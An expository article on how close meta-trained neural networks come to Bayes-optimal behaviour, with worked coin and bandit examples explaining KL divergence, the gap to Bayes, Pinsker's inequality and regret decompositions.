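# Measuring how close trained agents come to Bayes-optimal behaviour

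## What does it mean for a trained agent to be approximately Bayes-optimal?

An agent is Bayes-optimal for a collection of tasks if no other agent does better on average, given that each must work out the details of every new task from experience. This standard depends on which tasks the agent may face and how probable each one is. In Bayesian statistics, the ideal agent starts with those probabilities, updates them by Bayes' rule as observations arrive, and uses the result to predict or act. In work published since 2019, much of it from DeepMind, machine-learning researchers have argued that ordinary training pushes neural networks towards this ideal even though nobody programs Bayes' rule into them. Real networks only approximate the ideal, and researchers can measure how far they fall short. Some also claim that a network close to the ideal has something like beliefs about its task, but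 it is harder to settle whether the measurements support that claim.

### One coin with an unknown bias

Suppose a coin's probability of heads, $\theta$, is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and nobody sees its value. The coin then lands heads, heads, tails, heads. What probability should a forecaster give to heads on the next flip?

The observed frequency is 3/4, but the best forecast is 4/6. A coin of bias $\theta$ produces that run of four flips with probability $\theta^3(1-\theta)$, so Bayes' rule gives each possible bias a weight in proportion to that number. Averaging $\theta$ under those weights gives

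$$\frac{\int_0^1 \theta^4(1-\theta)\,d\theta}{\int_0^1 \theta^3(1-\theta)\,d\theta}=\frac{1/30}{1/20}=\frac{4}{6}.$$

After $h$ heads in $t$ flips, the same calculation gives $(h+1)/(t+2)$, which is known as Laplace's rule. This is the fraction of heads after adding one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the record. The order of the flips doesn't affect the result, so the agent only needs to remember the two counts. A hundred flips can produce $2^{100}$ different sequences but only 101 different pairs of counts. The counts are a sufficient statistic, which means a summary that loses nothing relevant to prediction or choice.

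The answer 4/6 is right only for the uniform draw. If the coin's bias is drawn from Beta(½, ½), which favours lopsided coins, the best forecast after the same four flips is 0.70. If the bias is 0.2 or 0.8 with equal chance, the best forecast is 13/17, or about 0.76. A claim that a forecaster is Bayes-optimal is therefore incomplete unless it names the draw.

A *task family* is the set of tasks an agent may face, each fixed by hidden parameters. In the coin example, the tasks are coins and the hidden parameter is the bias. The *prior* is the distribution from which those parameters are drawn. The word can also mean the distribution an agent acts as if it assumed, which may differ from the one actually used. The *belief state* is the probability distribution over whatever is hidden, given the whole history. After the four flips, it is proportional to $\theta^3(1-\theta)$. The *posterior predictive*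 is the forecast of the next observation, found by averaging the forecasts for each possible value of the hidden parameters, weighted by the belief state. The *Bayes-optimal predictor* for a family and prior always outputs the posterior predictive.

A belief state contains more information than the forecast it produces. Three heads and one tail give a forecast of 2/3, and so do 39 heads and 19 tails, so an observer who saw only that forecast could not tell the two records apart. One more head would raise the forecast to 0.71 after the short record but only to 0.67 after the long one.

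### Why training aims at the ideal

The training procedure is called memory-based meta-learning. Each round clears the network's memory, draws a task from the prior, generates a sequence from that task, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower the *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to what happened. The network never receives the coin's bias as an input. After training, the weights stay fixed, so the network holds whatever it learns about a new coin in its internal activity.

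Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) argued in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* that this procedure has the Bayes-optimal predictor as its target. In the coin example, some training sequences that begin heads, heads, tails, heads come from nearly fair coins, and more come from coins that favour heads. Overall, two thirds of these sequences continue with heads, as the integral above shows. The network receives the same input in each case, so it can output only one forecast, $q$. Its average loss is $-\tfrac23\log q-\tfrac13\log(1-q)$, which is lowest at $q=2/3$. Forecasting the raw frequency of 3/4 would add 0.025 bits to the average loss on that flip. The same reasoning applies after every other history.

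The general version takes one line. Write $\xi(x)$ for the probability of a whole sequence $x$ when a task first comes from the prior and the sequence then comes from the task. For any predictor $q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}[-\log q(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{\xi}[-\log \xi(x)]=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\xi\,\|\,q)\ge 0.$$

The right-hand side is the *KL divergence*, the expected extra log loss from forecasting with one distribution when outcomes follow another. Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* that, by Gibbs' inequality, it is zero only when $q$ and $\xi$ are the same distribution. Predicting each next symbol from $\xi$ means outputting the posterior predictive, so the optimum is unique except after histories that the task family cannot produce, where forecasts never affect the loss. The proof does not depend on the network's design.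 Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) stress this about their own version of the theorem in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*. Their theorem identifies the best function from inputs to forecasts but does not show whether any given network can represent or learn it.

For agents that act, performance is measured by return instead of loss. Return is the total reward over an episode, sometimes with later rewards discounted. The *Bayes-optimal policy* has the highest expected return when tasks are drawn from the stated prior and the agent isn't told their hidden parameters. Reinforcement learning on tasks sampled from that prior increases the average return over them, so the Bayes-optimal policy is almost by definition an optimum of training.

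Suppose an agent has two rounds, and in each it can take a safe option worth 0.55 or flip the unknown coin, which gives a reward of 1 for heads. On the first round, the flip is worth 0.5 on average. Taking the safe option twice earns 1.10. Flipping first, and flipping again only after a head, earns an average of $0.5+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23+\tfrac12\cdot 0.55$, or about 1.108. The Bayes-optimal policy therefore starts with the flip, despite its lower average reward on that round, because the result gives the agent information about the coin's bias. An agent that already knew the bias would do much better, averaging about 1.30. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more everyday example, a driver who must brake a few times to find out how slippery a track is and loses time on the first lap. Early losses of this kind are part of optimal behaviour, and a fair score should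 not count them as failures of learning.

The belief state summarises past observations for choosing actions, as the two counts do for prediction. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) gives the standard result that the agent's physical situation and belief state together are an exact sufficient statistic for decisions, so some optimal policy depends only on them. One can therefore treat the belief state as part of the state of the world and plan over the enlarged problem, called a *Bayes-adaptive* decision process. *VariBASed* (2026) credits the notion of a Bayes-optimal policy in this setting to Michael Duff's 2002 work, and adds that solving the enlarged problem exactly is infeasible in most interesting cases. This is much of the appeal of training a network to approximate the solution.

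Unlike the best predictor, the best policy need not be unique. With two unknown coins from the same prior, it makes no difference which one the agent tries first. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) therefore compared agents' rewards rather than their action probabilities in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*. Ortega and colleagues call a policy Bayes-optimal if it maximises value after *every* history, which is stricter than maximising average return from the start. In the two-round game, an agent that always begins with the coin gets the same return even if it has a bad plan for what to do after beginning with the safe option, so training on return alone doesn't correct that plan.

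### Where a real network can miss

The argument concerns the optimum, which a trained network reaches only under certain conditions. Ortega and colleagues concede that reaching the minimum is a strong assumption.

First, the network needs enough capacity, including memory. A predictor without memory must give the same forecast for the fifth flip whatever happened on the first four, so for the uniform-prior coin it can do no better than always predicting ½. Genewein and colleagues (2023) prove a general version of this limit, which extra computing power does not remove. A network with memory still needs at least as many distinguishable internal states as the ideal agent does. Mikulik and colleagues say that nobody knows how to measure a network's effective capacity precisely, so in practice one has to train the network to find out whether its capacity is sufficient.

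Training must also succeed. Gradient descent may stall or stop early, or training may include too few tasks. With too few tasks, it is also unclear which ideal applies. If training reuses the same eight coins, the prior covers only those eight, and the predictor with the lowest training loss infers which of them it faces. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) therefore uses two reference agents, a "memorizing" one whose prior is the finite training set and a "generalizing" one whose prior is the wider distribution behind it. A network can be close to either, so anyone reporting that it is nearly Bayes-optimal has to specify which.

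Finally, the test tasks must come from the training prior. If the ideal predictor for the uniform-prior coin is tested only on fair coins, it still forecasts a 4/6 chance of heads after three heads and one tail. On the next flip it loses an average of 0.085 bits to a rule that always answers ½, even though its forecast is correct under its prior, which does not especially favour fair coins. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, define the *gap to Bayes* as a predictor's expected log loss minus that of the Bayes-optimal predictor on the same sequences. This gap cannot be negative when the test parameters come from the training prior, but it can be when the experimenter fixes some of them by hand. A network may then score better than the Bayes-optimal predictor only because its forecasts happen to lean towards the values the experimenter chose.

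Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, name all of these as the main worries about applying the Bayesian picture to today's large models. They still expect behaviour to come closer to Bayes-optimal as models improve. This is much harder to test in a large language model than in a small network trained on coin flips from a known prior, because nobody can write down the large model's training distribution, so there is no known prior to score it against.

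### Behaviour, computation and belief

Calling an agent "approximately Bayesian" can mean three different things. One is that the agent *behaves* like the ideal agent, making nearly the same forecasts or achieving nearly the same return. Another is that it *computes* like the ideal agent, so that its internal states correspond to the ideal agent's statistics and change as they change. The most ambitious claim is that it *holds approximate beliefs* about what is hidden. Divergence and regret (the shortfall in return from a reference agent) measure behaviour. It is an open question how far a good score on behaviour supports attributing beliefs to the agent.

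Two agents can behave identically but compute their forecasts differently. There are 31 possible histories of up to four coin flips, counting the empty one, and an agent could look up the correct forecast for each in a table. Another agent could count heads and tails and calculate the same forecasts from the two counts, so both would score perfectly on every behavioural measure. Mikulik and colleagues use a concept from computer science to distinguish such machines. One machine *simulates* another if the second machine's states can be translated into states of the first in a way that preserves both the outputs and the steps from state to state. The counting machine simulates the table, because each history can be translated into its counts, but the reverse translation fails because the counter's single state for one head and one tail corresponds to two table entries, heads-tails and tails-heads.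 Trained recurrent networks showed a similar asymmetry in Mikulik and colleagues' experiments, probably because the networks distinguish some histories that the ideal agent merges.

Agarwal and colleagues say at the start of their paper that Bayesian behaviour gives no direct way to confirm a matching internal computation. Later they treat a close match in uncertainty, on tasks too varied to memorise, as strong evidence of Bayesian computation. Both positions are defensible. A network could use a memorised table for four flips, but not for a family of tasks with more members than any network could store, so behaviour becomes better evidence of the computation as the tasks get richer. Even then, some rule simpler than Bayesian updating might score just as well on the particular tests used.

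Belief also involves use. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) illustrates this with a small example. A hidden bit $\theta$ is either 0 or 1, and the task is to classify an input bit, flipping it when $\theta$ is 1. Two systems have the same prior, update in the same way, store the same probability that $\theta$ is 1, and report it correctly when asked. System A uses the stored probability when it classifies, while System B ignores it and always returns the input unchanged. After informative evidence, A is always right, and B is wrong whenever $\theta$ is 1. A divergence computed on their probability reports would be zero for both.

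Philosophers who tie belief to what an agent is disposed to do will be more hesitant to say that B believes $\theta$ is 1 than those who require only a stored representation. A case like B's is plausible for neural networks too. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) cites several findings that language models do not always use the information researchers can decode from their internal activity. We can also attribute beliefs by degree. For example, an agent might hold beliefs about the bias to within a stated accuracy, for coins from the training prior, in its forecasts but not in its bets.

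One way to look for such splits is to score an agent's actions directly against its beliefs. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) estimates an agent's beliefs and values separately from what it does, then measures how far the expected value of its chosen action falls short of the best single action under those estimated beliefs. This gap would be large for System B, but zero for an agent that acted faithfully on badly mistaken beliefs, even though that agent's regret against the Bayes-optimal policy could be severe.

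## How is a predictor's distance from the Bayes-optimal predictor measured?

The usual measure is how much higher the predictor's log loss is than the Bayes-optimal predictor's. Suppose that after some run of flips, the Bayes-optimal predictor gives heads a probability of 0.9 on the next flip, and a trained network gives it 0.8. If heads comes up, the network's loss is $\log_2(0.9/0.8)$, or 0.17 bits, higher than the ideal predictor's. If tails comes up, the network's loss is 1 bit lower, because it gave tails a probability of 0.2 and the ideal predictor gave it 0.1. When the coins come from the prior, 90% of runs that start this way continue with heads, so the network's loss is higher by an average of $0.9\times0.17-0.1\times1$, or 0.053 bits.

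This average is the KL divergence from the ideal forecast to the network's. For two forecasts $B$ and $Q$ over the possible next observations $b$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(B\,\|\,Q)=\sum_b B(b)\log\frac{B(b)}{Q(b)}.$$

The divergence is infinite if $Q$ assigns zero probability to an outcome that has positive probability under $B$. It is measured in bits with base-2 logarithms and in nats with natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The divergence depends on the order of the two forecasts, and swapping them in this example gives 0.064 bits.

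### Why extra loss equals divergence

The calculation above relied on the fact that, when tasks come from the prior, the next observation $x$ after any history $h$ follows the posterior predictive $B(\cdot\,|\,h)$. Averaging the difference in log loss over the next observation, and then over histories, gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{1}{Q(x\,|\,h)}-\log\frac{1}{B(x\,|\,h)}\right]=\mathbb{E}_h\left[\sum_b B(b\,|\,h)\log\frac{B(b\,|\,h)}{Q(b\,|\,h)}\right]=\mathbb{E}_h\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(B(\cdot\,|\,h)\,\|\,Q(\cdot\,|\,h)\big)\Big].$$

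The left-hand side is the gap to Bayes, which an experimenter can estimate by running both predictors on the same test sequences and subtracting their losses. The right-hand side compares the two forecasts directly, without using the outcome, so its estimate is much less noisy. Feder and Urbanke estimated both sides for a network trained on uniform-prior coins. The difference in loss over 256 flips was −0.0002 bits with a standard error of 0.0014, which is indistinguishable from zero. The divergence averaged 0.000012 bits, thirty times its standard error.

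The product of a predictor's step-by-step probabilities is the probability it gives to the whole sequence, so its log losses at each step add up to its log loss on the whole sequence. The expected per-step gaps between a predictor $Q$ and the Bayes-optimal predictor $B$ therefore add up to $\mathbb{E}[\log B(x_{1:n})/Q(x_{1:n})]$, the whole-sequence divergence that training minimises. If this total is 10 bits, the Bayes-optimal predictor typically gives the observed sequence about a thousand times more probability than $Q$ does.

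### Loss that no learner could avoid

The Bayes-optimal predictor also predicts less accurately than someone who already knows the coin's bias. This shortfall is *regret against full knowledge*, and it's easy to confuse with the gap to Bayes because many papers just call it "regret".

For the uniform-prior coin one can work out both. On the first flip, the best available forecast is ½, which loses an average of 0.279 bits to a forecaster who knows the bias. By the fifth flip, the Bayes-optimal predictor has cut this to 0.106 bits, and after a hundred flips to 0.007. A predictor that always answers ½ stays at 0.279 forever. On the fifth flip, then, 0.106 bits of its regret come from information that nobody had yet, and only the other 0.173 bits are its gap to Bayes. In general,

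$$\text{regret of the agent}=\text{regret of the Bayes-optimal predictor}+\text{gap to Bayes}.$$

The unavoidable part of the regret is limited. If the prior covers eight equally likely coins, the Bayes-optimal predictor always gives a sequence at least an eighth of the probability that the true coin gives it, so its total regret never exceeds $\log_2 8$, or 3 bits, however long the sequence is. Ortega and colleagues state more generally that average regret per step falls in proportion to $1/t$ after $t$ observations. When the hidden parameters vary continuously, the total keeps growing, but slowly. Feder and Urbanke give it as about $\tfrac{k}{2}\log_2 t$ bits for $k$ unknown numbers, which for a single coin means half a bit more each time the number of flips doubles.

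The gap to Bayes can itself have two causes. A network forecasts from an internal summary $z$ of the history, and either the summary has lost something useful or the output layer uses it badly. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, separates the two. If $B(\cdot\,|\,z)$ is the best forecast anyone could make from the summary alone, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(B(\cdot|h)\,\|\,Q(\cdot|z)\big)=\mathbb{E}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(B(\cdot|h)\,\|\,B(\cdot|z)\big)+\mathbb{E}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(B(\cdot|z)\,\|\,Q(\cdot|z)\big).$$

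The predictor that always answers ½ keeps no record of the flips, so its whole gap of 0.173 bits falls in the first term. A predictor that kept both counts but turned them into poor forecasts would have its whole gap in the second term. The loss gives only the total gap, so we have to look at the predictors' internal states to tell them apart.

### Gaps below zero

The gap to Bayes can be negative on hand-picked test tasks because the next observation no longer follows $B$, so the identity fails. In the earlier example with forecasts of 0.9 and 0.8, suppose the experimenter has chosen coins for which heads follows this history with probability $p$. The network's average excess loss is then $0.17p-(1-p)$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below about 0.855. At $p=0.8$, the network beats the Bayes-optimal predictor by an average of 0.064 bits. This equals the reversed divergence from the start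 of the section, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,B)$, which is the Bayes-optimal predictor's average excess loss if the network's forecast is correct.

Fixing some parameters is often useful because it shows experimenters which kinds of task a network handles badly. Feder and Urbanke did this for several of their sources, and one of the gaps was −0.0017 bits, with a standard error of 0.0020. Chance could explain the negative sign, but more test data need not remove it, because the true gap can be negative when parameters are fixed. It cannot be negative when averaged over all the settings, weighted by their probability under the prior.

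### The same error costs more near certainty

An error of 0.1 costs 0.053 bits when the ideal forecast is 0.9 and the network's is 0.8. It costs only 0.029 bits when they are 0.5 and 0.4. To see why, let the ideal forecast be $p$ and the network's be $p+\varepsilon$. In nats,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=-p\ln\left(1+\frac{\varepsilon}{p}\right)-(1-p)\ln\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-p}\right).$$

For small $u$, $\ln(1+u)$ is approximately $u-u^2/2$. Substituting this in, the terms in $\varepsilon$ cancel and the squared terms leave

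$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\approx\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2p}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2(1-p)}=\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2p(1-p)}.$$

Halving a small error therefore cuts the divergence to a quarter, and the divergence for a given error rises as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. The approximation works well at 0.5, where it gives 0.0289 bits for an error of 0.1 and the exact figure is 0.0294. At 0.9 it gives 0.080 bits for the same error, well above the exact 0.053, because the error is as large as the probability of tails. For forecasts of 0.9 and 0.89, the approximation gives 0.00080 bits and the exact figure is 0.00076. When the error is this small, swapping the forecasts also makes little difference, giving 0.00078 bits.

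Errors are cheapest at $p=\tfrac12$, where the rule becomes $2\varepsilon^2$. Pinsker's inequality turns this into a floor that holds for errors of any size and any number of outcomes:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(B\,\|\,Q)\ \ge\ 2\,\mathrm{TV}(B,Q)^2\ \text{ nats}.$$

Here TV is the *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two forecasts give to any event. For a coin, it is the difference between the two forecasts for heads. According to *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009), Pinsker published the first bound of this kind in 1964, and Csiszár and Kullback published their own versions in 1967.

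Pinsker's inequality is most useful for converting a published gap into a limit on errors in probability. A gap of 0.01 bits means that the average total variation is at most 0.059, and a gap of 0.001 bits means it is at most 0.019. These limits are loose for rare events. If an event has probability 0.01 and the network gives it 0.03, Pinsker's inequality guarantees a divergence of at least 0.0012 bits, but the true divergence is 0.0133 bits. A refined version in the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) guarantees at least 0.0099 bits. Pinsker's limit on total variation is uninformative when the divergence is above 2 nats, because the limit then exceeds 1. *On f-Divergences* (2018) shows that the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality is already tighter above 1.594 nats.

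Pinsker's inequality can also reveal mistakes in published figures. Agarwal and colleagues report that a transformer tracking a hidden state had an average divergence of 0.00011 nats and an average total variation of 0.018. A total variation of 0.018 requires a divergence of at least 0.00065 nats, or 0.00016 nats if total variation is defined without the usual factor of one half. Both minimums exceed the reported divergence, so the two figures can't both be right for the same set of forecasts, although either would put the network very close to Bayes-optimal.

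### What other measures miss

The table applies five measures to four pairs of forecasts for a single yes-or-no event. In each pair, the first forecast is the Bayes-optimal one and the second is the agent's.

| Measure | 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.5 and 0.4 | 0.01 and one in a billion | 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, Bayes to agent (bits) | 0.053 | 0.029 | 0.218 | 2.536 |
| KL, agent to Bayes (bits) | 0.064 | 0.029 | 0.014 | 2.536 |
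| Jensen–Shannon (bits) | 0.014 | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.531 |
| Total variation | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.8 |
| Difference in entropy (bits) | 0.253 | 0.029 | 0.081 | 0 |

The third pair shows the main weakness of *reverse KL*, the divergence from agent to Bayes. The agent gives almost no probability to an event that should happen one time in a hundred, which adds 0.218 bits to its expected log loss per forecast. Reverse KL weights each outcome by the agent's own probability for it, so this error barely affects the score. It is better at detecting the opposite mistake, where the agent still gives substantial probability to something the evidence has ruled out.

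Agarwal and colleagues report the divergence in the reverse direction, which is a problem for one of their tasks. The network has to learn a one-to-one matching between 20 inputs and 20 outputs, so the ideal forecast for a new input gives zero probability to any output that has already appeared. Transformers normally give every output at least a tiny probability, which makes the reverse divergence infinite. Their finite result, 0.00082 nats, suggests that they cut off very small probabilities or actually computed the other direction.

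*Jensen–Shannon divergence* is the mean of the KL divergences from each of two forecasts to their average. Comparing with the average keeps it finite, and it is symmetric and never exceeds 1 bit. Mikulik and colleagues used it to map how different training runs approached one another and the Bayes-optimal agent. A symmetric measure makes sense for this because most of the comparisons are between two networks, neither of which is the reference. To score networks against the ideal predictor, they used KL from Bayes to network. Jensen–Shannon would have been a poor substitute because it isn't the excess loss, and its upper limit makes disastrous forecasts look only moderately bad.

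Total variation measures the size of an error in probability but does not determine the divergence. Pinsker's inequality has no general converse. As *On Reverse Pinsker Inequalities* (2015) explains, total variation limits the divergence from above only if the ratio between the two forecasts' probabilities is bounded. In the third pair, that ratio is ten million and the divergence is 0.218 bits. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.49 have the same total variation, 0.01, but a divergence of about 0.0003 bits.

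When the quantity to predict is a number, researchers often measure the error of the mean. Li and Yang (2026), in *Learning to Infer*, show that under squared-error loss, a network's excess loss equals its mean squared distance from the posterior mean. They stress that the training loss determines which Bayesian quantity the network learns. Training on squared error does not reward a network for representing anything beyond the mean. If the next number is equally likely to be −3 or 3, a network that outputs 0 achieves the lowest possible expected loss, even though 0 never occurs. Chedid makes a related point about attention, which transformers use to combine information from earlier in a sequence. Computing the correct posterior mean does not by itself guarantee a correct forecast of the next symbol.

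Comparing only *entropies* is the weakest test of the five. Entropy measures how uncertain a forecast is, and forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1 are equally uncertain, so an agent that swapped the probabilities of heads and tails would get a perfect score. Agarwal and colleagues use the average difference in entropy as their main metric. They concede that matching entropy is necessary but not sufficient, and argue that their tasks leave little room for a wrong forecast with the right entropy. That seems too generous for the matching task, where a forecast spread evenly over the wrong outputs would have the right entropy if it included the right number of them. Their direct measurements of divergence are better evidence.

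### Which direction suits the approximation of a belief?

The direction of the KL divergence is easy to choose when scoring a trained predictor, because only the divergence from Bayes to agent equals the excess loss. The choice is less obvious when someone has to replace a complicated belief $p$ with a simpler one, $q$. Leike and Enßlin (2016) argue in *Optimal Belief Approximation* that $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$ is the right measure here too, and that much of the literature uses the wrong direction.

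Two requirements determine the form of the loss for announcing a distribution $q$ when one's actual belief is $p$. The loss should depend only on the probability that $q$ gave to what turned out to be true (*locality*), and announcing $p$ should give the lowest expected loss (*properness*). Let $L(q(s))$ be the loss when $s$ turns out to be true. Properness means that $\sum_s p(s)L(q(s))$, subject to the probabilities $q(s)$ adding up to 1, must be lowest at $q=p$. This requires $p(s)L'(p(s))$ to be the same constant for every $s$, and the only functions that satisfy it have the form $L(q)=-C\ln q+D$, which is log loss up to scale and a constant. Setting the expected loss of announcing $p$ to zero then gives the KL divergence from $p$ to $q$, up to scale.

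Leike and Enßlin trace the proof to a 1979 paper by José Bernardo. The proof has a gap when there are only two possible outcomes, as with a coin. The probability of heads then fixes the probability of tails, so locality excludes nothing, and squared error also meets both requirements. Leike and Enßlin close the gap by also assuming that the ranking shouldn't depend on an arbitrary reference measure, which roughly means that it shouldn't change when someone divides one outcome into several finer ones. Anyone who rejects that assumption can still use squared error for coins.

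People defend minimising the reverse divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$, in several ways. The most practical argument is that it is often much easier to compute, and Leike and Enßlin accept it when the better option is infeasible. Some authors also prefer its results when $p$ has two peaks. Suppose $p$ is an equal mixture of two bell curves of unit width, centred on −3 and 3, and $q$ must be a single bell curve. Minimising $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$ gives a wide curve centred on 0, where $p$ has little probability. Minimising the reverse gives a narrow curve on one of the peaks. Leike and Enßlin object that someone using the curve at 3 would be very confident that the value was near 3, when a different starting point for the calculation would have made them equally confident that it was near −3. They think neither the wide nor the narrow curve is acceptable and that the user should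 allow a richer set of approximations.

Leike and Enßlin disagree most directly with Tseng and Caticha, who derived the reverse direction from their own axioms. One of these axioms requires that approximating in two steps give the same result as approximating once. Leike and Enßlin reject it with an example from rounding, in which 1.49 becomes 1 if rounded straight to a whole number, but 2 if rounded first to 1.5. Approximation loses information, so they see no reason to expect the two results to agree. Their argument is persuasive, but it shows that the uniqueness of the measure depends on which axioms one accepts. They also accept that the reverse direction is right for the different task of updating a belief to satisfy new constraints.

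### What averaging hides

A published gap is nearly always an average over many histories, and very different networks can have the same average. If the ideal forecast is always 0.5 and a network always answers 0.53, its gap is 0.0026 bits. If another network matches the ideal predictor on 999 histories out of 1,000 but answers 0.1 on the last, where the ideal forecast is 0.9, its gap is 0.0025 bits. The first network's errors are harmless for most purposes, but the second network is occasionally badly wrong.

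The average divergence limits how common large errors can be. If it is 0.0025 bits, at most one history in ten can have a divergence above 0.025 bits, and at most one in a thousand can have a divergence above 2.5 bits. But these fractions weight histories by their probability under the prior, so a network could be wrong about every history of some rare type with little effect on its score. Its errors would be far larger on a test that concentrated on those histories.

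Averages over time have a similar problem. In one of Feder and Urbanke's tasks, each of 16 symbols stood for a pair of hidden coordinates, and the network had to work out the pairing anew in each sequence. On the last of 1,024 predictions, their largest network had a gap of 0.0024 bits. Its gaps over the whole sequence added up to 9.57 bits. That is an average of 0.0093 bits per prediction, about four times the final gap, because most of the loss came earlier, while the pairing was still partly uncertain. The total gap means that the ideal predictor typically gave the full sequence about 760 times as much probability as the network did.

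Summing the divergence over steps and averaging it are both valid, but readers need to know which one a paper uses. Mikulik and colleagues sum over 20 steps, so a score of 0.02 would mean an average of 0.001 per step. Agarwal and colleagues average over positions. Even after conversion to the same units, whether 0.001 bits per step is large or small depends on how much a simpler rule would lose on the same task.

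## How is regret against the Bayes-optimal policy measured, and what do exploring agents score?

The natural score for an agent that acts is its *regret against the Bayes-optimal policy*, which is how much less reward it earns, on average, than that policy earns on the same tasks. This regret is the counterpart of a predictor's gap to Bayes, but it is harder to calculate because the Bayes-optimal policy has to decide which evidence to collect as well as update on it. Many studies of exploring agents therefore measure regret against a reference that is easier to calculate, so we can't tell from their scores how close the agents came to Bayes-optimal behaviour.

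### Why compare returns instead of action probabilities?

Two equally good policies can choose different actions, for example when picking between two unknown coins with the same prior. The divergence between their action probabilities can then be infinite even though neither policy loses any expected reward. A milder form of this problem occurs when actions are nearly equal in value.

In *Agentic In-Context Learning*, Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) trained a small transformer on tasks in which it has to name a hidden target. Before answering, it can request noisy clues from several tools, which differ in reliability and in how much they reduce the reward. A correct answer earns 1 before these reductions, and a wrong answer earns nothing. Wu and colleagues trained the network on this final reward alone and calculated the exact value of every action. On 4,096 test histories, the network gave the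 optimal actions an average probability of 0.803, so about a fifth of its choices would be suboptimal, but its expected loss per decision was only 0.010. Many of the suboptimal actions were worth almost as much as the best one. When the researchers kept only histories in which the best action was worth at least 0.02 more than the next best, the probability of an optimal action rose to 0.923.

### Two regrets in a two-pull bandit

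A *bandit* is a task in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options, or "arms", without knowing how well each one pays. The two-round game is a small example, with the uniform-prior coin as arm A and the safe option worth 0.55 as arm B. The Bayes-optimal policy pulls A first, and again only after a head. An agent that already knew A's success rate would pull A whenever the rate was above 0.55, and would earn an average of

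$$0.55\times0.55+\int_{0.55}^{1}\theta\,d\theta=0.65125$$

per pull, or 1.3025 over the two pulls.

The table compares several policies with both references. *Thompson sampling*, a popular rule for bandits, draws one possible success rate from the belief state before each pull and acts as if that rate were true.

| Policy | Expected return | Regret against full knowledge | Regret against the Bayes-optimal policy |
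|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 1.1083 | 0.1942 | 0 |
| Always B | 1.1000 | 0.2025 | 0.0083 |
| Thompson sampling | 1.0736 | 0.2289 | 0.0348 |
| Random choice | 1.0500 | 0.2525 | 0.0583 |
| Always A | 1.0000 | 0.3025 | 0.1083 |

As with log loss, an agent's regret against full knowledge is the sum of a part that no learner can avoid, here 0.1942, and its regret against the Bayes-optimal policy. *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (Meng, Austin and Achim, 2026) gives this split in terms of costs and calls the two parts irreducible and excess regret. The irreducible part can be much larger. For example, an agent that always chooses B has a regret of 0.2025 against full knowledge, and 96% of that is irreducible.

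The same agent ignores all the evidence and still comes within 0.8% of the Bayes-optimal return. In a game like this one, a return close to the optimum is almost no evidence that the agent learns. It would be stronger evidence in a game where every policy that doesn't learn does badly.

Thompson sampling updates its beliefs perfectly but does worse than always choosing B. It pulls A first in only 45% of games, and it sometimes picks the worse-looking arm on the last pull, when new information is no longer useful. Beating Thompson sampling in a short game is therefore weak evidence that an agent is close to Bayes-optimal.

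Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, define "Bayesian regret" as the shortfall from the best policy for the true task, averaged over the prior. This standard definition compares the agent with one that already knows the task, so a paper can report Bayesian regret without computing what a Bayes-optimal agent would earn.

### How much does a wrong choice cost?

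Meng and colleagues also give exact formulas for both parts of the regret when the agent has two actions. For the irreducible part, let $\delta$ be the amount by which one action would beat the other if the agent knew the hidden parameters. After a history $h$, the regret that no agent could avoid on that decision is

$$D(h)=\tfrac12\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[|\delta|\,\big|\,h\big]-\big|\mathbb{E}[\delta\,|\,h]\big|\Big).$$

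Suppose the first pull of A gave a head. Then $\delta=\theta-0.55$, the average of $|\delta|$ is 0.2276 and the average of $\delta$ is 0.1167, so the unavoidable regret on the second pull is 0.0555. It would be zero if $\delta$ had the same sign for every possible value of $\theta$, because the agent would then know which arm was better. If arm B never gave a reward, for example, the agent would be just as unsure of A's success rate but would still choose A.

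The excess part depends on the difference in expected value between the two actions, given only what the agent has seen. Writing $\Delta(h)$ for this difference,

$$\text{excess regret}=\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\Delta(h)|\cdot\mathbf{1}\{\text{the agent picks the worse action}\}\,\big].$$

Each choice therefore adds its *action-value gap* to the regret, and the gap is zero for a right choice. The formula covers one decision. Over an episode, an action's value also includes what the agent could earn afterwards by playing optimally, and the excess regret is the sum of the gaps over the histories the agent reaches.

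In the two-pull bandit, the gap is 0.0083 on the first pull. On the second pull, it is 0.1167 after a head and 0.2167 after a tail. An agent that always starts with B makes the wrong first choice in every game and loses 0.0083 per game on average. An agent that starts with A but chooses wrongly one time in ten after a tail makes a mistake in only 5% of games, but loses 0.0108 per game on average.

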